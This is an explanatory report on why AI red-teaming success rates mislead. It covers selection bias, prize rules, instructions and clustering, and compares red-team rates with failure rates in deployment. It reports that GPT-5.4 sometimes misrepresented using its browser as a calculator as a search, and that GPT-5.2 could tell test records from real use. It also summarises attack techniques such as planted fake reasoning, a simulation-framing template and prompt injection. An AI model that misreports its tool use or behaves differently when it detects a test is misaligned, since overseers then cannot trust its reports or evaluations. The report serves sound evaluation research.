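About half of the 271,588 attempts gave a reason for the harmful action. Planting fake reasoning had the highest success rate of all 27 techniques, but testers used it in only 5% of attempts. They redefined words more than twice as often, even though that technique's success rate was less than half as high. If testers had chosen techniques mainly by how well they worked, they would have planted fake reasoning more often. But most techniques had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, and few testers could have noticed differences that small. Habit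 and familiarity may explain much of the imbalance. Stronger testers may also have preferred some techniques, so the success rates are only a rough guide to how well the techniques themselves work.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts used languages other than English, so the competition's overall success rate of 3.2% contains almost no information about how the agents handle attacks in those languages.

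The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One of them found a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and 63 nearly identical versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For two of the models, successes rose sharply around the time testers discovered templates that worked widely. The measured rate of successful attacks on a model therefore depends partly on whether, and how early, someone happens to find such a template.

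Gray Swan kept entrants from choosing models by name. It gave the models different aliases for each entrant and listed them alphabetically by alias, so the default model was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. This makes the comparison between models more credible. Entrants could still switch freely between scenarios and try an attack on one model after it had worked on another.

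Organisers can also influence wording directly. In a competition described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which put long attacks with elaborate stories at a disadvantage. At its small *DEF CON 33* contest in 2025, Gray Swan paid for attacks that the judges found interesting, which favours novelty. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in its Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge, which offset some of the attraction of easy targets.

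### Retries, stopping and submission

The prize rules matter even more once an attempt has failed or succeeded. In March and April 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and three AI companies sponsored a month-long competition with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

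In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a successful attack was called a "break", and each tester could earn credit for only one break of a given behaviour on a given model. The largest share of the money, $86,000, went to the people with the most breaks, with ties decided by speed. Another $45,000 was divided equally among breaks. For example, if testers made 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks, each would be worth $5. The first person to break a model on all of a week's target behaviours also earned a $300 bonus.

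Paying the same amount for every break encourages testers to collect the easy ones first, while the $300 bonus gives them a reason to work on the hard ones. Because only one break per target is credited, testers have no financial reason to attack a target again after a success, so they soon leave easy targets but keep making failed attempts on hard ones. Suppose attempts succeed 50% of the time on one target and 1% of the time on another. A tester who stops at the first success on each will need 102 attempts on average to get two breaks, a success rate of about 2%, even though the two targets' rates average 25.5%.

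Testers also chose between attacking an agent directly in conversation and using prompt injection. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and injections in 27.1%, so the overall success rate of 12.7% depends heavily on how often testers tried each.

The rules banned automated tools and barred participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the competition ended. The sharing ban should have slowed the spread of these attacks, but participants could still reuse their own and read those that researchers had already published. Automated judges gave immediate verdicts, so participants could drop an approach that was failing and repeat one that worked.

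Other organisers have discouraged retries. The *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest that ranked attackers by how many secrets they extracted and how few attempts they needed. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile-phone industry's trade body, GSMA, did not penalise failed attempts, but a high success rate improved a participant's chance of ranking higher. Both rules give testers a reason to think longer before each attempt and to avoid attempts that are unlikely to work. The same people attacking the same model would probably record a higher success rate under these rules than in a contest where retries don't affect the ranking.

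Finally, testers often decide which attempts anyone will judge. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, testers saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit the attack. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and the judges accepted 8,648, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Gray Swan (2024) reported that testers at its first competition submitted a smaller share, 10,000 of 100,000 attempts.

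Testers' choices affect both denominators. They submitted only the attempts they thought worth judging. Counting all attempts avoids that selection but treats every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, including any success that a tester overlooked or didn't bother to submit. The researchers had also deleted exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario. This prevents testers from inflating the counts by pasting the same text repeatedly, but the published totals can't show how often repeating the same attack works.

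### The effect of instructions

Organisers influence most of these choices through what they tell testers. In November 2026 Feffer and colleagues published the most detailed study of such instructions. Their review of 228 exercises and methods found that instructions vary in thirteen ways:

| What varies | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
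| Length | A single line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or a list of categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence |
| Target and access | A text chatbot, or a deployed agent reached through an API |
| Guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
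| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting roles |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, or a score fed back during the attack |
| Format of results | Free-form notes, or a fixed template |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of queries |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event, or separate unattended runs |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to AI safety; for models, reward signals or commands |

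Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm may work from instructions that have almost nothing in common. Instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often list things not to do, while instructions for models usually begin by assigning a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and often include a statement that no ethical limits apply.

The review covers instructions that organisers have written for both people and models. The researchers then ran simulations to measure the effect of instructions, using models rather than human testers for all the attacking, answering and judging.

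A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, including the one Anthropic had used with its crowdworkers in 2022. It rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies and their minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets. For bodily harm, the least detailed version asked for examples of physical harm in general, the next asked for examples of loss of life, and the most detailed also asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

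The same model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with PAIR, a published procedure in which the attacking model revises its prompt based on the target's answer and a score. The researchers tried the attacks on five models with openly available weights, 22,500 attacks in all, and obtained 20,812 usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

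| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. The effect of detail differed by type of harm. Between the lowest and highest levels of detail, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail helps an attacker focus but can steer it towards requests that the target's safeguards cover most heavily. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions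 named loss of life.

Adding detail also changed what the attacker was asking for. In the autonomy category, the middle level of detail covered copyright infringement, and the highest added a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Some of the measured effect of detail may therefore come from the change in topic.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because the researchers did not add or remove these features one at a time. Two of the five original sets contained examples and two contained definitions, so something else about those sets could have produced the difference. In a second run, a more advanced proprietary model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks. Neither feature had a significant effect in that run until the researchers dropped the part of their statistical model that allowed for other differences between the original sets. That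 part was the main protection against mistaking those differences for effects of examples or definitions.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of a red-teaming exercise matters nearly as much as the model being tested. In their main experiment, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. The two effects seem to be this close only among the five open models, which failed at fairly similar rates. When the researchers added a much more resistant proprietary model, their figures implied a factor of about 5.7 for a change of target. The length of the instructions had been the strongest predictor in the main experiment, but it had no detectable effect on the proprietary model.

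The simulations can't show how people would respond to the same changes. The effect on human testers could be smaller, since they bring their own experience and may skim or ignore the instructions. It could also be larger, since a crowdworker with half an hour may just work through the suggested topics. Either way, a low count of failures in some area is hard to interpret without knowing whether the organisers asked anyone to look there. The researchers recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them along the thirteen dimensions if the exact text would be dangerous to release.

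### Does automation remove the choice?

Automated red-teaming removes some sources of unevenness, such as boredom and the pursuit of prize money, and its operator can run exactly 100 attacks on every topic. In the simulations, each of the 45 sets of instructions got the same number of attacks, whereas in Anthropic's 2022 exercise a sixth of the workers supplied most of the data.

Within each topic, however, the attacking model still chooses the prompts. A language model asked for 20 harmful prompts will produce the kinds that its training has made likely, and it may never produce others. Some models also refuse to write attacks, as GLM-4.7-Flash did with its reasoning mode on, so the researchers turned that mode off. If a model refused only on certain subjects, the results would have gaps that might be hard to notice.

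Feedback changes what red-teamers try as the test goes on. In Blandfort and Graham (2025), *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, a model trying to trigger false alarms in a safety monitor succeeded with 20% of its first batch and 88% of later ones, after it had seen which attempts worked. A success rate averaged over the whole run therefore depends on how long the run lasted. The attacker will also drift towards whatever the scorer supplying the feedback counts as harmful. According to the 2024 survey of six exercises, developers had trained some of these scorers on an older collection of offensive conversations, which covered only certain kinds of offence.

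Operators can make an automated test repeatable, which is impossible with people. For the refinement step in the simulations, the researchers fixed the random seed and had the attacker always choose its most likely next word, so anyone with the same software should get much the same attacks. But a rerun reproduces the same selection of prompts rather than drawing a random sample, so it doesn't show how other prompts would have fared.

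Unlike a human tester, a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so an operator could record how likely it was to write a given prompt at that moment. Operators usually keep only the prompt and the verdict. Even a complete log would not immediately give the prompt's inclusion probability, because the attacker could have reached the same prompt after many different sequences of earlier attempts and scores. The log would also leave out whatever led a person to choose the goals, the instructions and the scorer.

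## Which way does free choice bias the rate, and by how much?

Red-teamers look for failures, so the rate they report is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use. It can also be lower, and comparing reported rates can rank two models in the wrong order. One formula describes the bias in all of these cases. The bias depends on whether testers favour the prompts that fail.

### The covariance formula

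Take ordinary use as the target population. Let *p*(*x*) be prompt *x*'s share of everything users send, *q*(*x*) its share of the red-teamers' attempts, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the system fails on it. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. Then

true rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

reported rate = Σ *q*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

where the second line is the average result over many repetitions of the test.

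The ratio *q*/*p* measures how heavily testers over-represent a prompt. A ratio of 60 means that it turns up 60 times as often in the test as in use. Averaged over users' prompts, the ratio equals 1, because Σ *p* × (*q*/*p*) = Σ *q* = 1. The reported rate is the average, again over users' prompts, of the ratio multiplied by *h*. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

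reported rate − true rate = Cov*ₚ*(*q*/*p*, *h*).

The reported rate is too high if testers over-represent prompts that tend to fail, which makes the covariance positive, and too low if they over-represent prompts that tend to be safe. If over-representation is uncorrelated with failure, the bias is zero, even when the testers' mix of prompts is unusual. This is probably why quota interviewers did well on most questions.

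A version of the same result holds for online surveys in which people choose whether to take part. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the bias as the covariance between each person's chance of taking part and their answer, divided by the average chance of taking part. Each person's chance divided by the average corresponds to *q*/*p*.

Prompts that users send and testers never try have a ratio of 0. The formula still counts them, and they pull the reported rate down if they fail more often than average. But the test doesn't show how often they fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a system fails only on prompts that make up almost all of ordinary use and almost none of the test. That system would pass the test nearly every time. A clean result therefore puts no upper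 limit on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links the two sets of prompts.

Prompts that only testers send need a separate term, because their *p* is zero and we can't divide by it. If they make up a share *s* of the attempts and the model fails on them at a rate *h*ₛ, they add *s* × (*h*ₛ − true rate) to the bias. Some automated attacks, for example, end in strings of characters that no ordinary user would type. If a fifth of the attempts are like this and the model fails on half of them, they add almost 10 percentage points to the bias when the true rate is close to zero.

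### Three kinds of prompt

Suppose 94% of the requests to an assistant are routine and fail 0.1% of the time. Another 5% are sensitive, such as questions about medication, and fail 2% of the time. The last 1% are adversarial and fail 20% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.094% + 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.394%.

A red team uses routine prompts for 10% of its attempts, sensitive ones for 30% and adversarial ones for 60%. It reports a failure rate of 0.01% + 0.6% + 12% = 12.6%, which is 32 times the true rate.

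| Prompts | Share of use | Share of test | Ratio | Failure rate | Effect on bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 94% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.1% | −0.08 |
| Sensitive | 5% | 30% | 6 | 2% | +0.50 |
| Adversarial | 1% | 60% | 60 | 20% | +11.80 |

The last column shows each group's failure rate multiplied by the difference between its share of the test and its share of use. The three effects add up to the full bias of 12.2 points, and nearly all of it comes from adversarial prompts. The system fails exactly as often on each kind of prompt in the test as it does in use, so the bias comes entirely from the different mix of prompts.

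Whether 12.6% is too high depends on the target population. For a security team that wants the failure rate among adversarial requests, which is 20%, the 12.6% figure is too low because 40% of the test prompts were milder.

The example also assumes that the testers' adversarial prompts work about as often as those of real attackers. Skilled testers may do better. If their prompts succeeded 40% of the time, the red team would report a failure rate of 24.6%. Weighting each group by its share of use would lower this to 0.594%, still about 1.5 times the true rate, because the weights correct the mix of groups but not the testers' choices within each group.

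### When the rate comes out too low

Testers can also miss the prompts that fail most. Suppose the adversarial group has two equal halves, one failing 5% of the time and the other 35%, so its average is still 20%. If the testers know only the techniques in the half that fails 5% of the time, their raw rate drops from 12.6% to 3.6%, which is still about nine times the true rate of 0.394%. Weighting the three groups correctly then gives an estimate of 0.094% + 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.244%, which is more than a third too low.

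Bethlehem gives a formula for the bias from this kind of gap and applies it to surveys that miss people without internet access. The bias is the share of the population that the survey can't reach, multiplied by the difference between the averages for those it can reach and those it can't. For the adversarial prompts, this is 0.5 × (5% − 35%), or −15 points. Adversarial prompts make up 1% of use, so the estimated overall rate is 0.15 points too low. Bethlehem adds that the bias need not shrink as internet access spreads, because the people still offline may differ more and more from everyone else. Similarly, the bias in red-teaming might not shrink as testers work through the known techniques, if developers also haven't defended against the techniques that testers haven't thought of.

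The missed half makes up only 0.5% of use, but that is large compared with the true rate of 0.394%. If those prompts never failed, the true rate would be 0.219%, and if they always failed, it would be 0.719%. The test results are consistent with any value in between, and testing another million prompts from the first half would not narrow that range.

Anthropic's 2022 exercise had such a gap, because the crowdworkers never tried the role-play attacks that the company's staff knew worked. Nobody can say how much this lowered the reported rate for any particular population, because that depends on how often real users would have tried role-play.

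Testers can also produce a negative covariance without missing any weaknesses. Prize rules that credit only one success per target can cause this, because testers then spend most of their attempts on the hard targets. Other testers don't choose the subjects where attacks succeed most often. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured discrimination and hate speech, although Ganguli and colleagues found that attacks seeking non-violent misconduct were relatively more successful.

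If the estimate is meant to describe ordinary use, it will usually be too high, because adversarial prompts are so rare there that almost any red team greatly over-represents them. An estimate that is too low becomes much more likely when it is meant to describe attacks by determined, well-informed people.

### How a safer model can look worse

A bias that stayed the same from model to model would leave comparisons intact. Testers respond to the model in front of them, however, and their mix of prompts changes with it. Suppose that two models face the same two categories of attack:

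| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, first category | 10% | 1% |
| Failure rate, second category | 30% | 25% |
| Testers' split between categories | 80/20 | 20/80 |
| Reported failure rate | 14.0% | 20.2% |

Model B fails less often in both categories but has the higher reported rate. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups of different sizes can reverse a difference that holds in every group. B would have had a failure rate of 5.8% with A's 80/20 split, and A would have had a rate of 26% with B's 20/80 split. B would have the lower rate on any mix that was the same for both models.

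Sensible testers would change the mix this way. Attacks in the first category work one time in ten on A and one time in a hundred on B, so testers facing B soon switch to the second category. B's reported rate is higher because its developers fixed most of the problems in the first category.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) offers some evidence that human testers adjust to the model. Paid red-teamers attacked GPT-5-Mini, a version further trained to choose which instructions to obey when they conflict, and that same version with a monitor checking its output. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original, 11.7% against the retrained model and 7.1% once the monitor was added. Each tester worked through a set of ten combinations of system and task type, with no task type repeated, which limited any drift towards particular tasks. But testers made more attempts per task against the two protected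 systems. Extra attempts give a system more chances to fail, so the per-task rates probably understate how much the defences helped. A per-attempt rate would have a different flaw, because the tasks that are hardest to break collect the most attempts.

A change of prompts also altered a comparison between models at Anthropic. In earlier work, researchers there tested models on a fixed set of prompts and found that putting 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation before each prompt made the output considerably less toxic. When crowdworkers attacked the models freely, Ganguli and colleagues saw no difference between models given the 14 examples and models given a single ordinary one. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than live conversation. Both results may well be correct for the distribution of prompts each used.

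Random assignment kept the best of these crowdworkers from being concentrated on one model. They could still change tactics once they saw how a model responded, even though they didn't know which model it was.

### Why more prompts do not help

Making more attempts doesn't reduce the bias, because the covariance formula doesn't depend on sample size. If the red team in the three-group example makes ten times as many attempts but chooses prompts the same way, its rate will still center on 12.6%, with less random variation.

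Even a small bias can mislead readers when the test is large. Suppose the true rate is 1% but the testers' habits produce an estimate of 2%. With 200 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0% to 4% and includes the true rate. With 20,000 prompts, it runs from 1.8% to 2.2% and excludes it. The larger test's estimate is no further from the truth, but its narrower interval will make readers confident in the wrong rate.

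Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". He splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population. The first factor, *ρ*, is the correlation across the population between being in the sample (1 if in the sample, 0 if not) and the quantity of interest. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The equation follows from algebra alone and holds for every sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are accurate.

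Random selection keeps *ρ* extremely small, typically about 0.00005 in magnitude for a simple random sample of the US electorate of about 230 million people. When people choose for themselves whether to respond, *ρ* can't be expected to be nearly that small. Meng estimated *ρ* for the 2016 presidential election from a large online survey, using nearly 36,000 respondents who public records confirmed had voted. The state estimates centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters and on about −0.005 for Donald Trump's, so Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to respond.

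Suppose that half the electorate supports Trump and that the polls reach 1% of all eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, which is Meng's rough guess at the combined size of all the election's polls. A *ρ* of −0.005 then means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else. The difference would be hard for any pollster to notice, but it puts Trump on 47.5% instead of 50%. A simple random sample of 400 people typically misses by the same 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Meng calls this their effective sample size. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would claim a margin of error below 0.1 points.

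Measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, the error equals *ρ* × √(*N* − 1), where *N* is the population size, so for a given *ρ* it grows with the population. Consistent with this, Meng found that the more people voted in a state, the further Trump's actual share tended to lie outside the survey's confidence interval. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a poll for the 2024 election. If *ρ* and the fraction sampled stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

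The middle factor of Meng's equation shrinks as the sample grows, but this makes a larger red-teaming exercise more accurate only if *ρ* stays the same. When testers double their attempts and keep their habits, *ρ* rises by a factor of about √2, which cancels the gain. The covariance formula is easier to apply to prompts than Meng's equation because it doesn't require a count of all prompts.

Meng's effective sample size does carry over. In the three-group example, the red team's 12.6%, taken as an estimate of the failure rate in use, has an effective sample size of about a quarter of one randomly chosen request. A single random request would almost certainly not fail, giving an estimate of 0%, which is only 0.4 points from the true rate. The red team's estimate is 12.2 points too high however many prompts it tries. The red team might still be very good at finding failures to fix.

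Large self-selected samples have sometimes been badly wrong. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize in which anyone could vote on a website. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose a new translation of the Bible, for which Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned. Before the 2006 Dutch election, three polls using self-selected online panels of 1,000, 2,500 and 2,000 people missed the parties' seat totals by an average of 1.27, 1.45 and 2.00 seats. A poll using a random sample of 2,600 missed by an average of 0.36. This was one election, and the random sample was interviewed face to face instead of online, so the method of selection may not explain the whole difference.

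Nobody can work out *ρ* from a sample alone, because the variable that records who is in the sample equals 1 for everyone in it. Meng could estimate *ρ* for 2016 because the election showed how people actually voted. Likewise, a red team can't calculate its bias from its own results, because it would also need to know how often the system fails on prompts the team didn't try.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object in *Big data, big problems* that Meng's approach is suited only to estimating a population average and does not account for measurement error. They were defending a large COVID-19 survey that they thought had served its purposes well. Both objections apply to red-teaming. A developer who runs the same prompts on each new version of a model mostly wants to know what changed, and a stable bias may do little harm to that comparison. Errors by the judge also add a bias that Meng's equation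 excludes by assumption.

### How many testers stand behind a result

Red-team results are also less precise than you would expect from the number of prompts. Testers have favourite tricks and their own level of skill, so prompts by one person tend to succeed or fail together, and a tester's hundredth prompt adds less information than a new tester's first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests. If each tester writes *m* prompts and the results of two prompts by the same tester have a correlation of *r*, then

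design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives another effective sample size. If 20 testers write 100 prompts each and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 2,000 prompts carry about as much information as 183 independent ones. Unlike Meng's figure, this one accounts for extra random variation but not selection bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between Meng's measure and the older one survey statisticians use for samples with unequal weights.

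With an average success rate of 12.6%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the testers' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so one tester might succeed 3% of the time and another 25%. Treating the 2,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.2% to 14.1%. Allowing for the clustering by tester widens it to about 7.8% to 17.4%. Both intervals are far above the true rate of 0.394%, because the extra width accounts only for chance in which 20 people took part. It doesn't account for habits that all testers share, in the way that all twelve observers at Rothamsted tended to overestimate the height of the wheat.

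More prompts from the same testers would barely increase the effective sample size. If the 20 testers wrote 1,000 prompts each, it would rise from 183 to 198, and it could never exceed 200. If 200 testers wrote ten prompts each, the total would still be 2,000 prompts, but the effective sample size would be about 1,050.

Uneven effort reduces precision further. Relatively few of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers made most of the nearly 39,000 attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others. If *r* were 0.1, the effective sample size would be at most about 760, compared with about 3,000 if every worker had made the same number of attacks. The 0.1 is only an assumption, but relying heavily on a few people reduces precision whenever *r* is above zero.

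Kaur takes a stricter view of testers who adapt as they go. She counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the response to the last, as a single trial. In her view, an independent repetition would need a new start with a different tester or random seed, so the 20 testers supply 20 observations. This seems right for estimating how often a determined attacker eventually gets through, but it is too strict for estimating the average success rate per attempt, since one person's later attempts still add some information about that rate.

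Repeated responses to one prompt form clusters too. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an earlier model, which counted 4 failures among 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. The 4 failures suggest that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts can produce a bad response. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the share of those that were bad from the published numbers. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were bad.

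Analysts don't have to guess *r*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated using how closely the results within each cluster agree. If they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, the calculation gives the ordinary standard error. This method needs plenty of data, so it may be unreliable for a team with 20 testers. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size tested. Both methods require a record of who wrote each prompt, so a published total of 252 successes in 2,000 attempts isn't enough to compute a valid interval.

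## How far are red-team rates from failure rates in ordinary use?

The three-group example used invented numbers, but OpenAI has measured both kinds of rate on the same models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across seven categories of harm, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed roughly 60 to 1,200 times as often on deliberately difficult prompts as in ordinary use. In two more categories, the model never failed on the difficult prompts but did fail with real users. The difficult prompts were also little better than chance at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common with the next model.

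### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

The difficult prompts, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. To measure failures in ordinary use, the researchers randomly sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. They used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge the responses.

| Kind of failure (GPT-5.4) | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 responses | Ratio |
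|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No fixed ratio converts red-team failure rates into failure rates in ordinary use. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in ordinary use, eight times as common as graphic violence, but on difficult prompts the model failed 2.5 times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult hate prompts fell from 11.7% to 5.7%, while hateful responses in ordinary use rose from 11.4 to 39.0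 per 100,000. Changes in what users sent may explain some of that rise.

OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so you would expect a strongly positive covariance between selection and failure. But once developers fix the problems that a set of prompts exposes, a newer model can do well on the set and still fail elsewhere. This may have happened with non-violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in ordinary use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

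The choice of prompts may not account for the whole gap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company runs the difficult prompts on the model without the safeguards used in its products. If it tested GPT-5.4 the same way, those safeguards may have prevented some failures in ordinary use. The difficult prompts also came from users, so the ratios could be quite different for attacks that red-teamers invent.

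### Simulating a deployment before release

A developer can observe failures in use only after releasing a model. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast them with a method they call deployment simulation, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
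3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of failure and count how many responses fail. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.2. They selected the conversations at random, which makes this a probability sample of past traffic, but only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached. The simulation also stops after one response, so it can't capture how users would have reacted to the new model.

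The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, of which 11 concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations and most of the others concerned misleading behaviour, such as inventing facts or misreporting a tool's output. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then replaced them six weeks later with forecasts from an improved version of the method. By then the model was public, but nobody on the team had looked at its failure rates in use.

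OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measured accuracy by how many times too high or too low each forecast rate was. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10, and the average was 1.75. The worst errors were about ten times larger than the median. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

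To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because these were the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would not, on its own, have made any forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Past traffic therefore seems a good stand-in for future traffic, at least between successive versions of one chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a new model can do very different things.

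Failure rates may differ between tests and ordinary use even when the prompts are the same. The covariance formula assumes a model is equally likely to fail on a given prompt in both settings, which may be wrong if the model recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks that look like exams, so red-team prompts might be harder to recognise as tests.

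### Difficult prompts as a forecast

Developers often use difficult prompts to decide whether a new model is safer than the last one. Williams and colleagues checked whether failure rates on such prompts rose and fell with the rates in ordinary use. Across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, the rate in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

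The 54% figure somewhat understates how well the difficult prompts predicted changes. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on the difficult prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Without extremism, they predicted correctly in 7 of 10 cases, and simulation did in 9. In the 14 cases where the rate in use changed by less, the difficult prompts predicted correctly 9 times and simulation 8. But the extremism rate in use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a test on which every model scores perfectly can't detect such a change.

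The researchers also tried to convert the rates on difficult prompts into rates in use. For each kind of harm, they fitted a line relating the two rates, on logarithmic scales, across the three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for simulation on the same nine categories. This suggests that a test on difficult prompts can help a developer estimate rates in use if the developer already knows how the two rates were related for earlier models.

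The two large misses were in categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts. The converted forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000 against a true rate of 11.4, and for extremism it was 0.1 against a true rate of 4.6. Simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

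Simulation had more trouble beating a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and simulation was more accurate in 8 of these, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. A developer that has measured the previous model's failures in use therefore already has a fairly good forecast for the next model, but outside red-teamers usually don't have those measurements.

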